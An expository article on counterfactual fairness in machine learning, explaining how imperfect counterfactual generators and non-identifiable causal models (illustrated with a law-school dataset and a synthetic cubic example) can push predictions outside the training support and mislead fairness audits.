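# Distribution shift from imperfect counterfactual generation, and prediction outside the training support

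## Counterfactual generators, fair prediction and training support

Some machine-learning methods need to know what a case would have looked like had one attribute been different. For example, a law school may predict an applicant's first-year grade from her college grades and entrance-exam score, and may want her to get the same prediction she would have got as a man. Her record as a man doesn't exist, so the school uses a counterfactual generator, a function or model that takes an observed case and returns what the case would have been under another value of the attribute. The school then feeds the generated record into a predictor trained on real applicants. If the generator is wrong, the generated records can differ as a group from the records of real men, and some can fall where the training data contained no applicants. Low training error then gives little assurance that the predictions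 are accurate.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, studied the law-school case using survey data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They believed that college grades, exam scores and first-year grades are all affected by how society treats people of different races and sexes. A predictor fitted to such data reproduces those effects in its predictions for new applicants.

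Deleting the race and sex columns does not make a predictor fair, and can make it less fair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that prices on car colour alone will overcharge this group. If the insurer also uses race, then in a linear model the regression removes the part of the preference for red that race explains, leaving the part due to aggression.

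American employment law contains a version of the same question. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court majority read the statutory ban on sex discrimination at work as a but-for test, which directs a court to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The Court also stressed that the statute protects individuals, so an employer who fires one woman for being insufficiently feminine and one man for being insufficiently masculine has broken the law twice, even if women and men as groups fare about equally. But the legal test is narrower than what Kusner and colleagues wanted. It concerns intentional treatment, and the Court's examples compare two employees who are alike in everything but sex. In a causal account, whatever sex influences can also change, so the applicant's male counterpart may well have different grades.

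### Structural causal models and the three steps

Working out that counterpart requires an account of how the records come about. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors, which no observed variable causes. In one of the law-school models, a student's college grade average is the sum of a constant, a contribution from race, a contribution from sex, and a remainder that is independent of race and sex. The exam score has an equation of the same form.

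Given the equations, computing a counterfactual takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the observed record.
2. Action: replace the equation for the attribute with the new value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on the attribute, with the background factors as inferred.

In an invented example, the fitted equations put the average college grade at 3.2 for women of the applicant's race and 3.1 for men of that race, and the applicant has a 3.5. Her remainder is her grade minus the women's average, or 0.3. Adding it to the men's average gives her male counterpart a 3.4.

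A record can have more than one possible counterfactual. In a second law-school model, a hidden variable called knowledge raises both grades and exam scores, with random scatter in each, so one record is compatible with many levels of knowledge. Abduction then yields a probability distribution over knowledge, and the last step yields a distribution over counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoid this by assuming that, for a given value of the attribute, the features and the background factors determine each other exactly. Every case then has one counterfactual, and the generator is an ordinary function, x′ = G(x, a, a′), of the features, the actual attribute value and the new one. They expect a strong statistical link between features and background factors to be enough in practice.

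The true counterfactual is the case that the real causal process would have produced for the same individual under the other attribute value. An estimated counterfactual is a learned or assumed generator's approximation of that case. No dataset contains both versions of one person, so the true counterfactual cannot be observed. The gap between the two matters more when a learned model replaces hand-written equations. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) presents a method for adjusting the internal activations of neural networks, and relies on whatever generative model suits the data to produce the counterfactuals. The method therefore works on many kinds of data, but how well it can enforce fairness depends on the quality of the generated counterfactuals.

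### Counterfactual fairness and total effect

Counterfactual fairness is the requirement that a prediction be the same for an individual and for that individual's true counterfactual. Write A for the attribute, X for the other observed features, U for the background factors and Ŷ for the prediction. In the definition of Kusner and colleagues, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

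for every y and every value a′ that the attribute can take. The subscript gives the value to which the action step sets the attribute. Both sides condition on the same person's actual record, and this is what makes the requirement one about individuals. A weaker rule could ask only that the average prediction stay put when one changes everybody's sex. A predictor could pass that test while favouring half the population and penalising the other half.

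A predictor can meet the requirement without using any generated case if it relies only on quantities that the attribute does not influence. In the law-school data no observed score qualifies, so Kusner and colleagues predicted from the inferred background factors. This reduced accuracy modestly. The root-mean-square error on first-year grades was 0.873 with every feature, including race and sex, and 0.894 without the race and sex columns. It was 0.918 when predicting from the remainders and 0.929 when predicting from inferred knowledge.

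They also tested the two ordinary predictors for unfairness by generating counterfactual students from the hidden-knowledge model and comparing the predicted grades. Changing a student's race shifted the predictions, though somewhat less for the predictor without the race and sex columns. Changing sex hardly shifted them, because the fitted influence of sex on grades and exam scores was very weak. So the unfairness in these data concerned race, and the female applicant is just a convenient illustration. The test also assumes that the hidden-knowledge model is correct, so its results are only as reliable as that model.

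Some philosophers doubt that the question makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry describes an argument by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann that nobody can cleanly separate sex from the traits that go with it. If being likely to study mathematics is part of what being male amounts to in a given society, then "the same applicant, but male" has no settled meaning. Kusner and colleagues grant that race and sex stand in for complex chains of events, but reply that an imagined intervention on sex can serve as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each perhaps feasible alone. They point to experiments that randomise the names on job applications. The reply seems adequate if the modeller says which interventions the shorthand covers, but it gives no guidance on which ones to pick, and different choices will give the applicant different counterparts.

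Total effect (TE) turns the requirement into a number. It is the average absolute difference between the predictions for individuals and for their true counterfactuals:

TE = E|Ŷ_{A=a} − Ŷ_{A=a′}|

A predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when its total effect is zero. If the effect is not zero, its average can hide a large gap for a few people. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues instead limit the gap for each individual, with the aim of finding predictors that are roughly fair under several rival causal models at once. In the deterministic case, no individual's prediction may change by more than a fixed amount ε.

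### Terms for the predictor

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* explains the rationale. The modeller wants low expected loss over the distribution that produces the cases but does not know that distribution, so they use the average training loss as a substitute. The substitute works well with enough data and a limited class of candidate functions, but the argument assumes that all cases come from one fixed distribution.

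The Bayes-optimal predictor is the function with the lowest possible expected loss. For squared error, it is the conditional mean, E[Y | X = x, A = a]. Its definition does not include any fairness requirement, and it can have a large total effect.

The training support is the region of inputs where the training distribution places probability. The training data do not determine the function outside this region. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states formally that, for any finite window of training inputs, infinitely many processes agree inside the window to any fixed tolerance and disagree arbitrarily outside it. Zhou and colleagues accordingly hold that ERM can approximate the Bayes-optimal predictor only within the support.

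Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs between training and use, while the distribution of the output given the input stays the same; *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives a standard definition. A change in the distribution of the output given the input is called concept drift or, in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), concept shift. A clinic whose patients become older on average has covariate shift, even if its old records include patients of every age it now sees.

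Domain adaptation means training a model for a target distribution using labelled data from one or more related source distributions. Some target data are also available, but they are usually unlabelled. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes the usual aim as reducing the disparity between source and target.

Domain generalisation is the harder task of learning to predict on a target distribution using data only from source distributions, with none from the target. Most of the work surveyed in *Domain Generalization* (2021) uses several sources, in the hope that patterns stable across all of them will also hold in the target.

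### Where generated cases reach a predictor

Some methods give a predictor generated cases at prediction time, so errors in the generator directly affect the answers people receive. Plug-in counterfactual fairness (PCF), the method of Zhou and colleagues, runs a trained predictor on an applicant and on her generated counterpart, then averages the two outputs, weighted by group frequency. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) also leaves the trained model unchanged. Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers instead of one, and the method uses the available counterfactuals to reduce the difference between a person's set and their counterpart's.

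Estimated counterfactuals can also enter the training data. Zhou and colleagues propose counterfactual risk minimisation (CRM), which trains the predictor on both the observed cases and their estimated counterfactuals. Each counterfactual keeps the label of the person it came from. A generator error then affects the fitted function, and therefore its predictions even for people whose own records nobody altered.

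The last use of generated cases is in audits, such as the law-school test above, which measure a predictor without changing it. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) describes a medical audit that starts from a real chest X-ray, for example of a 52-year-old white man with disease, and generates the image as it might have looked had he been 22, healthy, Black or female. The generator follows the three steps, using learned functions that run backwards to recover the background factors and forwards to recompute the case. A faulty generator in an audit does not harm patients directly, but it can cause the audit to report unfairness in a sound model or miss it in a bad one. Total effect is vulnerable to these errors because its definition requires true counterfactuals. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in their law-school experiment by training a generative model on the real data and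 treating its simulated students as the population, so they knew every true counterfactual by construction.

### The running example

A small artificial population makes it possible to follow each error exactly. The attribute A is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A single background factor U is uniform on [0, 1] and independent of A. The observed feature and the outcome are

X = U + A

Y = X³ + U + noise,

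where the noise has mean zero and is independent of everything else. One can think of U as ability, X as a test score that the attribute pushes up by one point, and Y as a later result on some arbitrary scale. The example is a relative of a synthetic task that Zhou and colleagues call *Cubic-Reg*, in which U follows a normal distribution. A uniform U gives the training support sharp edges: scores run from 0 to 1 in group 0 and from 1 to 2 in group 1.

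Since U = x − a, x and a determine U, and the Bayes-optimal predictor is x³ + (x − a). For a person in group 0 with score x, abduction gives U = x, action sets A to 1, and prediction gives a score of x + 1, so the true counterfactual of (x, 0) is (x + 1, 1). Similarly, the true counterfactual of (x, 1) is (x − 1, 0).

The best predictor is as accurate as possible here, but it is very unfair. For someone in group 0 with a score of 0.4, the best prediction is 0.064 + 0.4 = 0.464. Their true counterpart in group 1 has a score of 1.4 and a best prediction of 2.744 + 0.4 = 3.144, so the gap is 2.68. In general, the gap is (U + 1)³ − U³ = 3U² + 3U + 1. Its average over the population is 3.5, which is the total effect of the best predictor.

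We now add a faulty generator that is exact from group 1 to group 0 but adds 1.5 to the score instead of 1 from group 0 to group 1. A single wrong equation for X would cause errors in both directions, so this fault is more like that of a generator with a separately learned map for each direction, only one of which is accurate.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training support of the score | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
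| Best predictor | x³ + x | x³ + x − 1 |
| True counterfactual | (x + 1, 1) | (x − 1, 0) |
| Faulty generator's output | (x + 1.5, 1) | (x − 1, 0) |

For the person with a score of 0.4, the faulty generator returns a counterpart with 1.9 instead of 1.4.

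## Why data do not settle the true counterfactual

An analyst with enough records would detect the faulty generator that adds 1.5, because it turns the scores of group 0 into scores between 1.5 and 2.5, and no real member of group 1 scores above 2. Other generators reproduce the distribution of scores in group 1 exactly but still give almost every individual the wrong counterpart, and collecting more data doesn't reveal the error.

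### The mirror-image generator

A generator could send a score x in group 0 to 2 − x in group 1. Scores in group 0 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the outputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, just as the real scores in group 1 are. But someone with a score of 0.8 gets a counterpart with 1.2, when the true counterpart has 1.8. The best prediction is 1.8³ + 0.8 = 6.63 for the true counterpart and 1.2³ + 0.2 = 1.93 for the generated one.

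| Score in group 0 | True counterpart | Mirror counterpart | True gap in the best prediction | Gap under the mirror generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.33 | 7.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5.32 | 0.62 |

An audit that used this generator would estimate the total effect of the best predictor at 3.62, close to the true 3.5. But its estimates for individuals would be badly wrong, and it would rank the people most affected by the attribute among the least affected.

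One might hope to rule the mirror generator out by studying the causal process. Data alone cannot do this, because there is a causal model in which the mirror generator is correct. Call the equations of the running example the shift model. The mirror model has the same form, except that the attribute also turns the background factor upside down:

Shift model: X = U + A, Y = X³ + U + noise

Mirror model: X = V + A, Y = X³ + V + noise, where V = U if A = 0 and V = 1 − U if A = 1

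If U is uniform on [0, 1], so is 1 − U. V therefore has the same distribution in both groups, and the two models imply the same records. They also imply the same distribution of outcomes for every experiment, including one that assigns A at random or fixes everyone's score at some value. The models differ only in what would have happened to a particular person under the other attribute value, and an experimenter never observes the same person under both values.

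Judea Pearl's hierarchy, also known as the ladder of causation, separates questions into three levels. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, illustrate them with aspirin. Observation gives the share of aspirin takers who recover. An experiment gives the share who would recover if doctors gave everyone aspirin. A counterfactual concerns whether a patient who took aspirin and recovered would have recovered without it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open, so the mirror model is not unusual.

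Individuals can be paired with different counterparts without changing each group's distribution. In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) call this freedom a measure-preserving indeterminacy. They conclude that without extra assumptions, nobody can reliably achieve counterfactual fairness, "even with infinite data".

This also affects methods that use no generated cases. A predictor that uses only x − a, the inferred background factor in the shift model, is perfectly fair under that model. Under the mirror model, changing the attribute turns 0.8 into 0.2, so the same predictor is unfair. Predicting from background factors, as Kusner and colleagues did, therefore guarantees fairness only if the chosen model is correct, and the data cannot show which model is correct when both fit equally well.

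### Assumptions that narrow the answer

The mirror model looks absurd if U stands for ability, because it implies that the most able woman would have been the least able man had she been male. The formal conditions for identifying counterfactuals turn such judgements into explicit assumptions.

Ma and colleagues state their assumptions in a 2023 version of the paper. They divide the features into those the attribute may influence and those it does not. Among people who match on the uninfluenced features, both attribute values must occur, and no hidden cause may affect both the attribute and the influenced feature. The influenced feature must be a single number, and within each group it must be a smooth, strictly increasing or decreasing function of one background factor.

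Under these assumptions only two counterfactuals remain possible. Write F_a(x) for the share of group a that scores x or less. The candidates are

x′ = F_{a′}⁻¹(F_a(x)) and x′ = F_{a′}⁻¹(1 − F_a(x)).

The first formula, x + 1 in the running example, keeps a person's rank within the group, and the second, 2 − x, reverses it. Ma and colleagues train their generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's outputs from real cases. They prove that, ignoring fitting error, the generator converges to one of the two formulas. Its starting point and the optimisation algorithm determine which one.

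They describe the difference between the two answers as negligible when the feature varies little within the target group, and show that the average difference is at most twice the feature's standard deviation in that group. In the running example, that limit is 0.58 and the actual average difference is 0.5, half the width of the group's range. They compared their method with others on synthetic and semi-synthetic data whose background noise had a variance of only 0.01. Such low noise tends to keep the two answers close together, so the good results on these data are weak evidence about harder cases.

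Their remedy is to train ten generators and penalise the predictor for the largest gap found with any of them. This is a sensible precaution, but it can make the predictor less informative. Suppose a predictor in the running example had to be fair under both formulas. Under the formula that preserves rank, it would have to treat 0.8 in group 0 like 1.8 in group 1. Under the formula that reverses rank, it would have to treat 0.2 in group 0 like 1.8 in group 1. It could then no longer distinguish a weak member of group 0 from a strong one. A smaller penalty avoids this extreme but leaves some unfairness under one of the formulas.

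Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that the counterfactual is unique under a slightly stronger assumption, namely that the background factor U is independent of the attribute and the feature either rises with U in both groups or falls with U in both groups. This condition excludes the mirror model, where the score rises with U in group 0 and falls with U in group 1. If more U always means a higher score, a person's rank on the score within their group equals their rank on U. The distribution of U is the same in both groups, so the person keeps that rank when the attribute changes, which fixes their counterfactual score.

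Invertibility alone does not settle the counterfactual. The mirror model is invertible, since x and a determine U. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) gives the exact requirement for invertible mechanisms: all the models that fit the data must recover the same background factor, up to an invertible relabelling that does not depend on the feature's causes. The mirror model fails this requirement because it flips U in only one group. Flipping U in both groups would be harmless, because prediction would undo the flip made in abduction.

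Zhou and colleagues also assume invertibility. This assumption does not determine which equations to use, so a modeller who learns an invertible latent model from data still needs something like the shared direction.

The problem gets worse with several features, which real applicant records nearly always have. Suppose the attribute shifts two test scores by fixed amounts, and each person's deviations from the group averages are independent and follow the same normal distribution. A generator could rotate the pair of deviations by any angle before adding the shift and still reproduce the other group's distribution exactly, so there are infinitely many candidates instead of two. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues note that it is unclear how to extend the one-direction condition to several dimensions when the background factors are independent of the attribute.

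Even for one feature, this is a strong assumption. It implies that a woman at the 80th percentile of women would have been at the 80th percentile of men had she been a man. If some women had met much more discrimination than others, the least affected could rank high among women but would have ranked only in the middle among men. The score would then depend on two background factors, and the score alone would not be enough to separate them.

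### Hidden causes and wrong graphs

In both the shift and mirror models, the background factor U is independent of the attribute. Without that restriction, a third model, the no-effect model, fits the same records. In this model the attribute does not influence the score, so X = U. A hidden cause makes U range from 0 to 1 in group 0 and from 1 to 2 in group 1. If a person in group 0 scores 0.8, their counterpart in group 1 also scores 0.8. Nobody in group 1 scores below 1, so even a perfect generator would return a case outside the training support.

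An experiment that assigned A at random would distinguish the no-effect model from the shift model, but nobody can assign race or sex. Sex is determined at conception by something fairly close to a random draw, but the law-school records cover only admitted students. If admissions treated men and women differently, sex and ability may be correlated among those students.

Additional variables can sometimes replace the missing experiment. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove uniqueness for two such cases, each with further technical conditions:

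- An instrument influences the attribute, has no other route to the feature, and is independent of the background factor. It must take at least as many values as the attribute.
- A backdoor variable accounts for the whole dependence between the attribute and the background factor. This result also covers features with several dimensions, provided the variable influences the background factor strongly enough.

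One test of the backdoor result was a drawing task, in which the method was given one point of an ellipse and had to infer the rest. Its average error was 1%, compared with more than 6,500% for two networks that ignored the causal structure. In a second test, the method estimated the download speed a video stream would have achieved at another picture quality, and a simulator supplied the true answers. The method's squared error was 4.1% of a standard simulation method's when the picture qualities in the data were chosen at random, 10.0% with an instrument and 10.4% with a backdoor variable.

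These are good results, but video streaming suits the theory unusually well. A faster link always raises the download speed, which justifies the one-direction assumption, and engineers can randomise picture quality freely. An analyst studying race or sex has no similar justification for the assumption and cannot randomise either attribute.

Where no such variable exists, researchers can still test how much a hidden cause would matter. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) did this for the law-school data in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. In their graph, race influences college grades and exam scores, and grades influence exam scores. They first fitted the graph without any hidden cause and trained a predictor on the residuals, which is fair if that model is right. Then they refitted the model with a chosen correlation between the error terms for grades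 and exam scores, as if something like family income had raised both. They used the refitted model to generate a counterfactual counterpart for each student, and measured unfairness as the average squared difference between the predictions for students and their counterparts. Because the correlation cannot be estimated from the data, they tried a range of values and left experts to judge which were plausible.

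Unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the second. A British survey of health-service staff, with three correlated features, gave a similar curve. In both datasets, the predictor remained less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not.

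That comparison offers limited reassurance. Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their outputs were from the fair predictor's, not by the gap between each person and their counterpart. An accurate predictor can differ from the fair one for reasons unrelated to race. The test also covers only hidden causes that link the features to each other, whereas the no-effect model needs a hidden cause that involves the attribute.

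A modeller can also draw the arrows wrongly. Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, give the example of a salary predictor that takes a person's car as an input. Salary influences the choice of car. If the modeller reverses that arrow, the car appears to be a cause of salary that race does not affect, so the predictor uses it without restriction. They simulated data with this structure and ran two existing methods, each with the true graph and with the reversed one. They measured unfairness as the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of predictions under different values of the sensitive attribute, which is roughly how far one distribution must move to become the other.

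| Method | Graph | Prediction error (RMSE) | Distance between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from background factors and unaffected features | True | 1.34 | 3.07 |
| Predict from background factors and unaffected features | Reversed arrow | 1.30 | 3.79 |
| Penalise the gap between counterfactuals | True | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Penalise the gap between counterfactuals | Reversed arrow | 1.29 | 3.84 |

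The wrong graph made both methods less fair and slightly more accurate, so an analyst who chose between graphs by testing predictions on fresh data would have chosen the wrong one. In a second experiment, the graph lacked the arrow from the attribute to a feature, and the damage was greatest for a small group that the attribute affected strongly. For the method that predicts from background factors, the distance between that group and the largest one rose from 2.55 to 3.62, while the distance between the two largest groups rose only from 1.10 to 1.24. The true harm could be larger, because the measure compares whole distributions and would not detect a predictor that swapped individuals around as the mirror generator does.

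Ma, Zhang and Guo's method, CLAIRE, needs no graph from the user. It learns its own generator and reached distances of 2.58 and 2.63 in the reversed-arrow experiment. Duong, Li and Xu (2023), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, also do without a full causal model. They train an encoder so that, given its output, the attribute should add nothing to the prediction. Such methods may well do better than a method with a bad graph. But a method that uses only data will produce the same predictor whether the shift model or the mirror model is true, so it can be right in both cases only if that predictor is fair under both models. Ma, Zhang and Guo grant that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model.

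Another response is to carry uncertainty about the causal graph through to the result. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) resample the data many times, run an algorithm that searches for causal graphs on each sample, and repeat the fairness audit under every graph it finds. The user supplies only restrictions, such as which variables come first. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, too many to compare by hand.

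In their simulated test, the audit asked how many of a classifier's negative decisions would turn positive if the attribute changed from 0 to 1. For one classifier, the answers under different restrictions were:

| Restriction on the graph | Share of negative decisions that switch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0 to 68% |
| The attribute comes before both features | 60% | 50 to 71% |
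| The attribute has no arrow to the first feature | 0.3% | 0 to 5% |

The data and the classifier were the same throughout. The last interval is narrow because the restriction removed the route by which the attribute could have had an effect, so its narrowness is not evidence that the classifier is fair.

Findings on real data need the same caution. Valério and colleagues audited classifiers that predict reoffending from American court records without seeing race. When race, age and sex were placed first in the graph, changing white defendants to Black turned 42% of one classifier's negative predictions positive (interval 41.7% to 42.3%). This agrees with other evidence of racial bias in these data. But the method assumes no hidden variables, and the equations fitted to each graph were linear, so the interval covers only disagreement among the graphs the search returned.

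### Whether there is a fact to find

So far, the problem has been that each person has a true counterfactual but the data are not enough to identify it. The objection that nobody can cleanly separate sex from the traits that go with it is stronger, because it implies that no true counterfactual exists.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at modularity, the assumption that any one mechanism in a causal model can be changed while the rest stay intact. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Rates within departments were about equal, and the overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Pearl's diagram of the case has one arrow from sex to admission and another path that passes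 through choice of department. The diagram treats sex as a trait that a person has before its social consequences and that causes them.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann count many of these consequences as part of sex itself, so they deny that the arrows in a causal diagram stand for separate mechanisms. They would replace causal diagrams with diagrams of the features that constitute a group, and ask how the group's social meaning would change if those features changed.

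Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects defining discrimination as a "treatment effect of race" on otherwise identical people. She argues that calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so identifying discrimination requires a theory of the social practices that make up the racial category and a moral theory of what is fair. Comparing a person with a counterfactual counterpart cannot replace either theory.

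If this is right, a generator of counterfactuals for race or sex has no true counterfactual to match, and no assumption about ranks or graphs can supply one. Pearl and others reply that a counterfactual can make sense even if we cannot carry out the intervention. That answers the objection that nobody can change a person's sex, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that the imagined change has no definite content.

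A better reply is to treat race as a bundle of components, such as skin colour, neighbourhood and dialect, and to intervene on one at a time. This is close to the shorthand defence of Kusner and colleagues, and in both cases someone must still decide which components matter for fairness.

One reply, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe as the predominant view in causal inference, is to intervene only on what a decision-maker perceives. Experiments that vary the names on job applications work this way. Nobody's race changes, so the puzzle about changing it does not arise. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note that supporters of this view commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, the legal term for intentional discrimination, and that if the two are the same, such studies could establish or discredit claims in court. This equivalence is doubtful because a name can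 also suggest class or neighbourhood, and the researcher has to decide whether those impressions belong to the perception of race.

For a predictor, the perceived-attribute reply means changing the recorded attribute and nothing else. The counterpart of (0.8, 0) is then (0.8, 1), so no generator is needed and the mirror problem disappears. The resulting test is narrower, because it detects whether the predictor responds to the attribute itself but misses any unfairness that has already shaped the grades and scores. In the running example, it also requires a prediction for group 1 at a score that no member of that group has, which is outside the training support.

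Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, take a more practical approach and offer principles for stating the assumptions and choices that counterfactual methods usually leave implicit. This seems the most workable position for anyone who still uses generators. A modeller can state a causal model, say which intervention it represents, and measure a generator's error against the counterfactuals the model implies. The error is then well defined even for someone who doubts that people have true counterparts of another race or sex. However, the measurement cannot establish that the stated model is the right one for judging fairness.

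## How learned generators add their own error

Suppose the modeller has stated a causal model and it is the right one. In the running example this is the shift model, so a person in group 0 with a score of 0.4 has a true counterpart with 1.4. A generator that learns the equations from data can still return some other score. Images make this much harder. A brain scan can have more than three million values, nobody can write equations for them by hand, and researchers fit neural networks instead. They mostly use four kinds:

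- A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses a case into a code, and a decoder that rebuilds the case from the code and the attributes.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its outputs from real cases.
- A normalising flow is a chain of invertible functions that turns a case into random noise and back.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from a case in many small steps. Running the steps backwards turns a real case into noise, which then serves as its background factors.

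### Checking a generator without the true counterfactual

Three properties hold for counterfactuals in every causal model, or at least in every invertible one. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turns them into tests that can be run without true counterfactuals. Here f(x, a, a′) is the generator's output when it changes the attribute of case x from a to a′.

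- Composition: f(x, a, a) = x. Setting the attribute to the value it already has should change nothing. The test measures the distance between input and output after one or more such null interventions.
- Effectiveness: the output has the attribute value that the user asked for. A classifier trained on real cases usually judges this.
- Reversibility: f(f(x, a, a′), a′, a) = x. Changing the attribute and changing it back should return the original case. This holds only if a case and its attributes determine the background factors exactly.

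Monteiro and colleagues tried the tests on coloured images of handwritten digits, using two deliberately bad generators. One returned its input unchanged. It had perfect composition and reversibility, but the classifier detected the requested digit only 10.5% of the time. The other was a VAE without its encoder, which used a random code instead of the input. It produced the requested digit 97% of the time, but its composition error was 19.0, compared with 6.0 for the same VAE with the encoder.

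A generator can also pass all three tests and be wrong. The table shows the test results for generators in the running example. Each generator starts from group 0, and the classifier assigns every score above 1 to group 1.

| Generator | Composition error | Reversibility error | Outputs classed as group 1 | Average distance from the true counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
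| Draws a random member of the requested group | 0.33 | 0.33 | 100% | 0.33 |
| Adds 1.5, subtracts 1 on the way back | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Adds 1.5, subtracts 1.5 on the way back | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Mirror image | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.5 |

The random generator ignores the person, yet its counterfactuals are on average closer to the truth than those of the mirror generator, which scores perfectly on all three properties. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) describes these properties as necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. That is correct, but a generator can satisfy them by being right for a causal model other than the true one.

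Many image studies therefore add a realism test that compares the generated cases with real ones as a group. This test would detect the generator that adds and subtracts 1.5, but not the mirror generator. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) also measures minimality, which means the output should differ from the original only in the requested attribute. The output should move away from the original class, but no farther from it than real members of the new class are.

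The classifier that measures effectiveness can be wrong. When Monteiro and colleagues trained it on images in which colour was correlated with the digit, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, so the test is more reliable for comparing generators than for certifying a single generator.

### Inferring the background factors

An encoder can leave part of the attribute in the code. In the running example, the correct code is x − a. Suppose a network instead learns x − 0.5a and rebuilds the score by adding 0.5a. It reproduces every record exactly, but its codes run from 0 to 1 in group 0 and from 0.5 to 1.5 in group 1, so they still carry information about the attribute. The person with a score of 0.4 then gets a counterpart with 0.9, a score that no member of group 1 has.

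Training a VAE includes a penalty that pulls the codes towards a single normal distribution, which discourages attribute information from leaking into them. Monteiro and colleagues point out that the penalty doesn't guarantee that the code is free of the attribute, or that the real background factors are normally distributed.

A generator can also make the opposite error and lose the individual's particular features. After ten null interventions, the composition error of the VAE for coloured digits grew from 6.0 to 17.4, so its output was almost as far from the original image as a random digit would be. The version that ignored its input had an error of 19.0.

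A larger code preserves more detail but can make the decoder ignore the attribute. If the code already records that a face is smiling, the decoder can rebuild the image without using the "smiling" attribute, so changing the attribute has little effect. Monteiro and colleagues saw this in a hierarchical VAE, which stores codes at several resolutions. Inferring all 42 codes from the original face gave a composition error of 3.7 and an effectiveness score (F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.85 for smiling. Inferring only 8 and drawing the rest at random raised effectiveness to 0.93 but also raised the composition error to 20.9. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals* describes a related remedy, penalizing the code more heavily, which makes the model rely more on the attribute but reproduce the image less exactly.

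A standard GAN has no encoder, so it cannot infer anything about a particular person. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) added one, which let a GAN carry out all three steps. But adversarial training does not require the output to resemble the input, so Monteiro and colleagues had to add a penalty for changes under null interventions.

Normalising flows avoid approximate inference, because running the functions backwards recovers the noise exactly. Composition and reversibility then hold up to rounding error. Leaks can still occur, because the faulty code x − 0.5a is invertible and a badly fitted flow could learn it.

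Diffusion models are only approximately invertible. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the noising process reaches pure noise only in the limit, so the inferred noise retains traces of the image, and errors build up across the steps. The paper's model, RadCF, uses flow matching, which learns a continuous path between noise and data and reaches pure noise in finite time. RadCF works on compressed images, so it can't recover detail that the compression discards.

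### Changing the attribute

An intervention should change the chosen attribute and whatever that attribute causes. A learned generator may also change attributes that are only correlated with it. Monteiro and colleagues trained a VAE on digits whose colour depended on the digit, then tested whether it could change the digit and keep the colour.

| Training images | Average colour error, original data | Average colour error, data resampled to break the correlation |
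|---|---|---|
| Colour independent of the digit | 1.3% | not needed |
| Colour tracks the digit, some combinations never occur | 10.7% | 6.4% |
| Colour tracks the digit, but 1% of images have a random colour | 8.5% | 2.3% |

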